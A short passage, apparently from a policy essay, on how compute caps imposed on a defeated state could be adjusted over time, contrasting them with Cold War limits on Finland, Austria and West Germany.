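Adjusting the terms later could also be harder than it was in the Cold War. The limits on Finland, Austria and West Germany loosened over time, which gave those states a reason to be patient. A compute cap would instead have to tighten as training became more efficient, and the defeated state could easily see each reduction as a new punishment. Victors could lower this risk by writing the schedule of reductions into the original settlement, along with dates for ending other restrictions if the state had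 complied.
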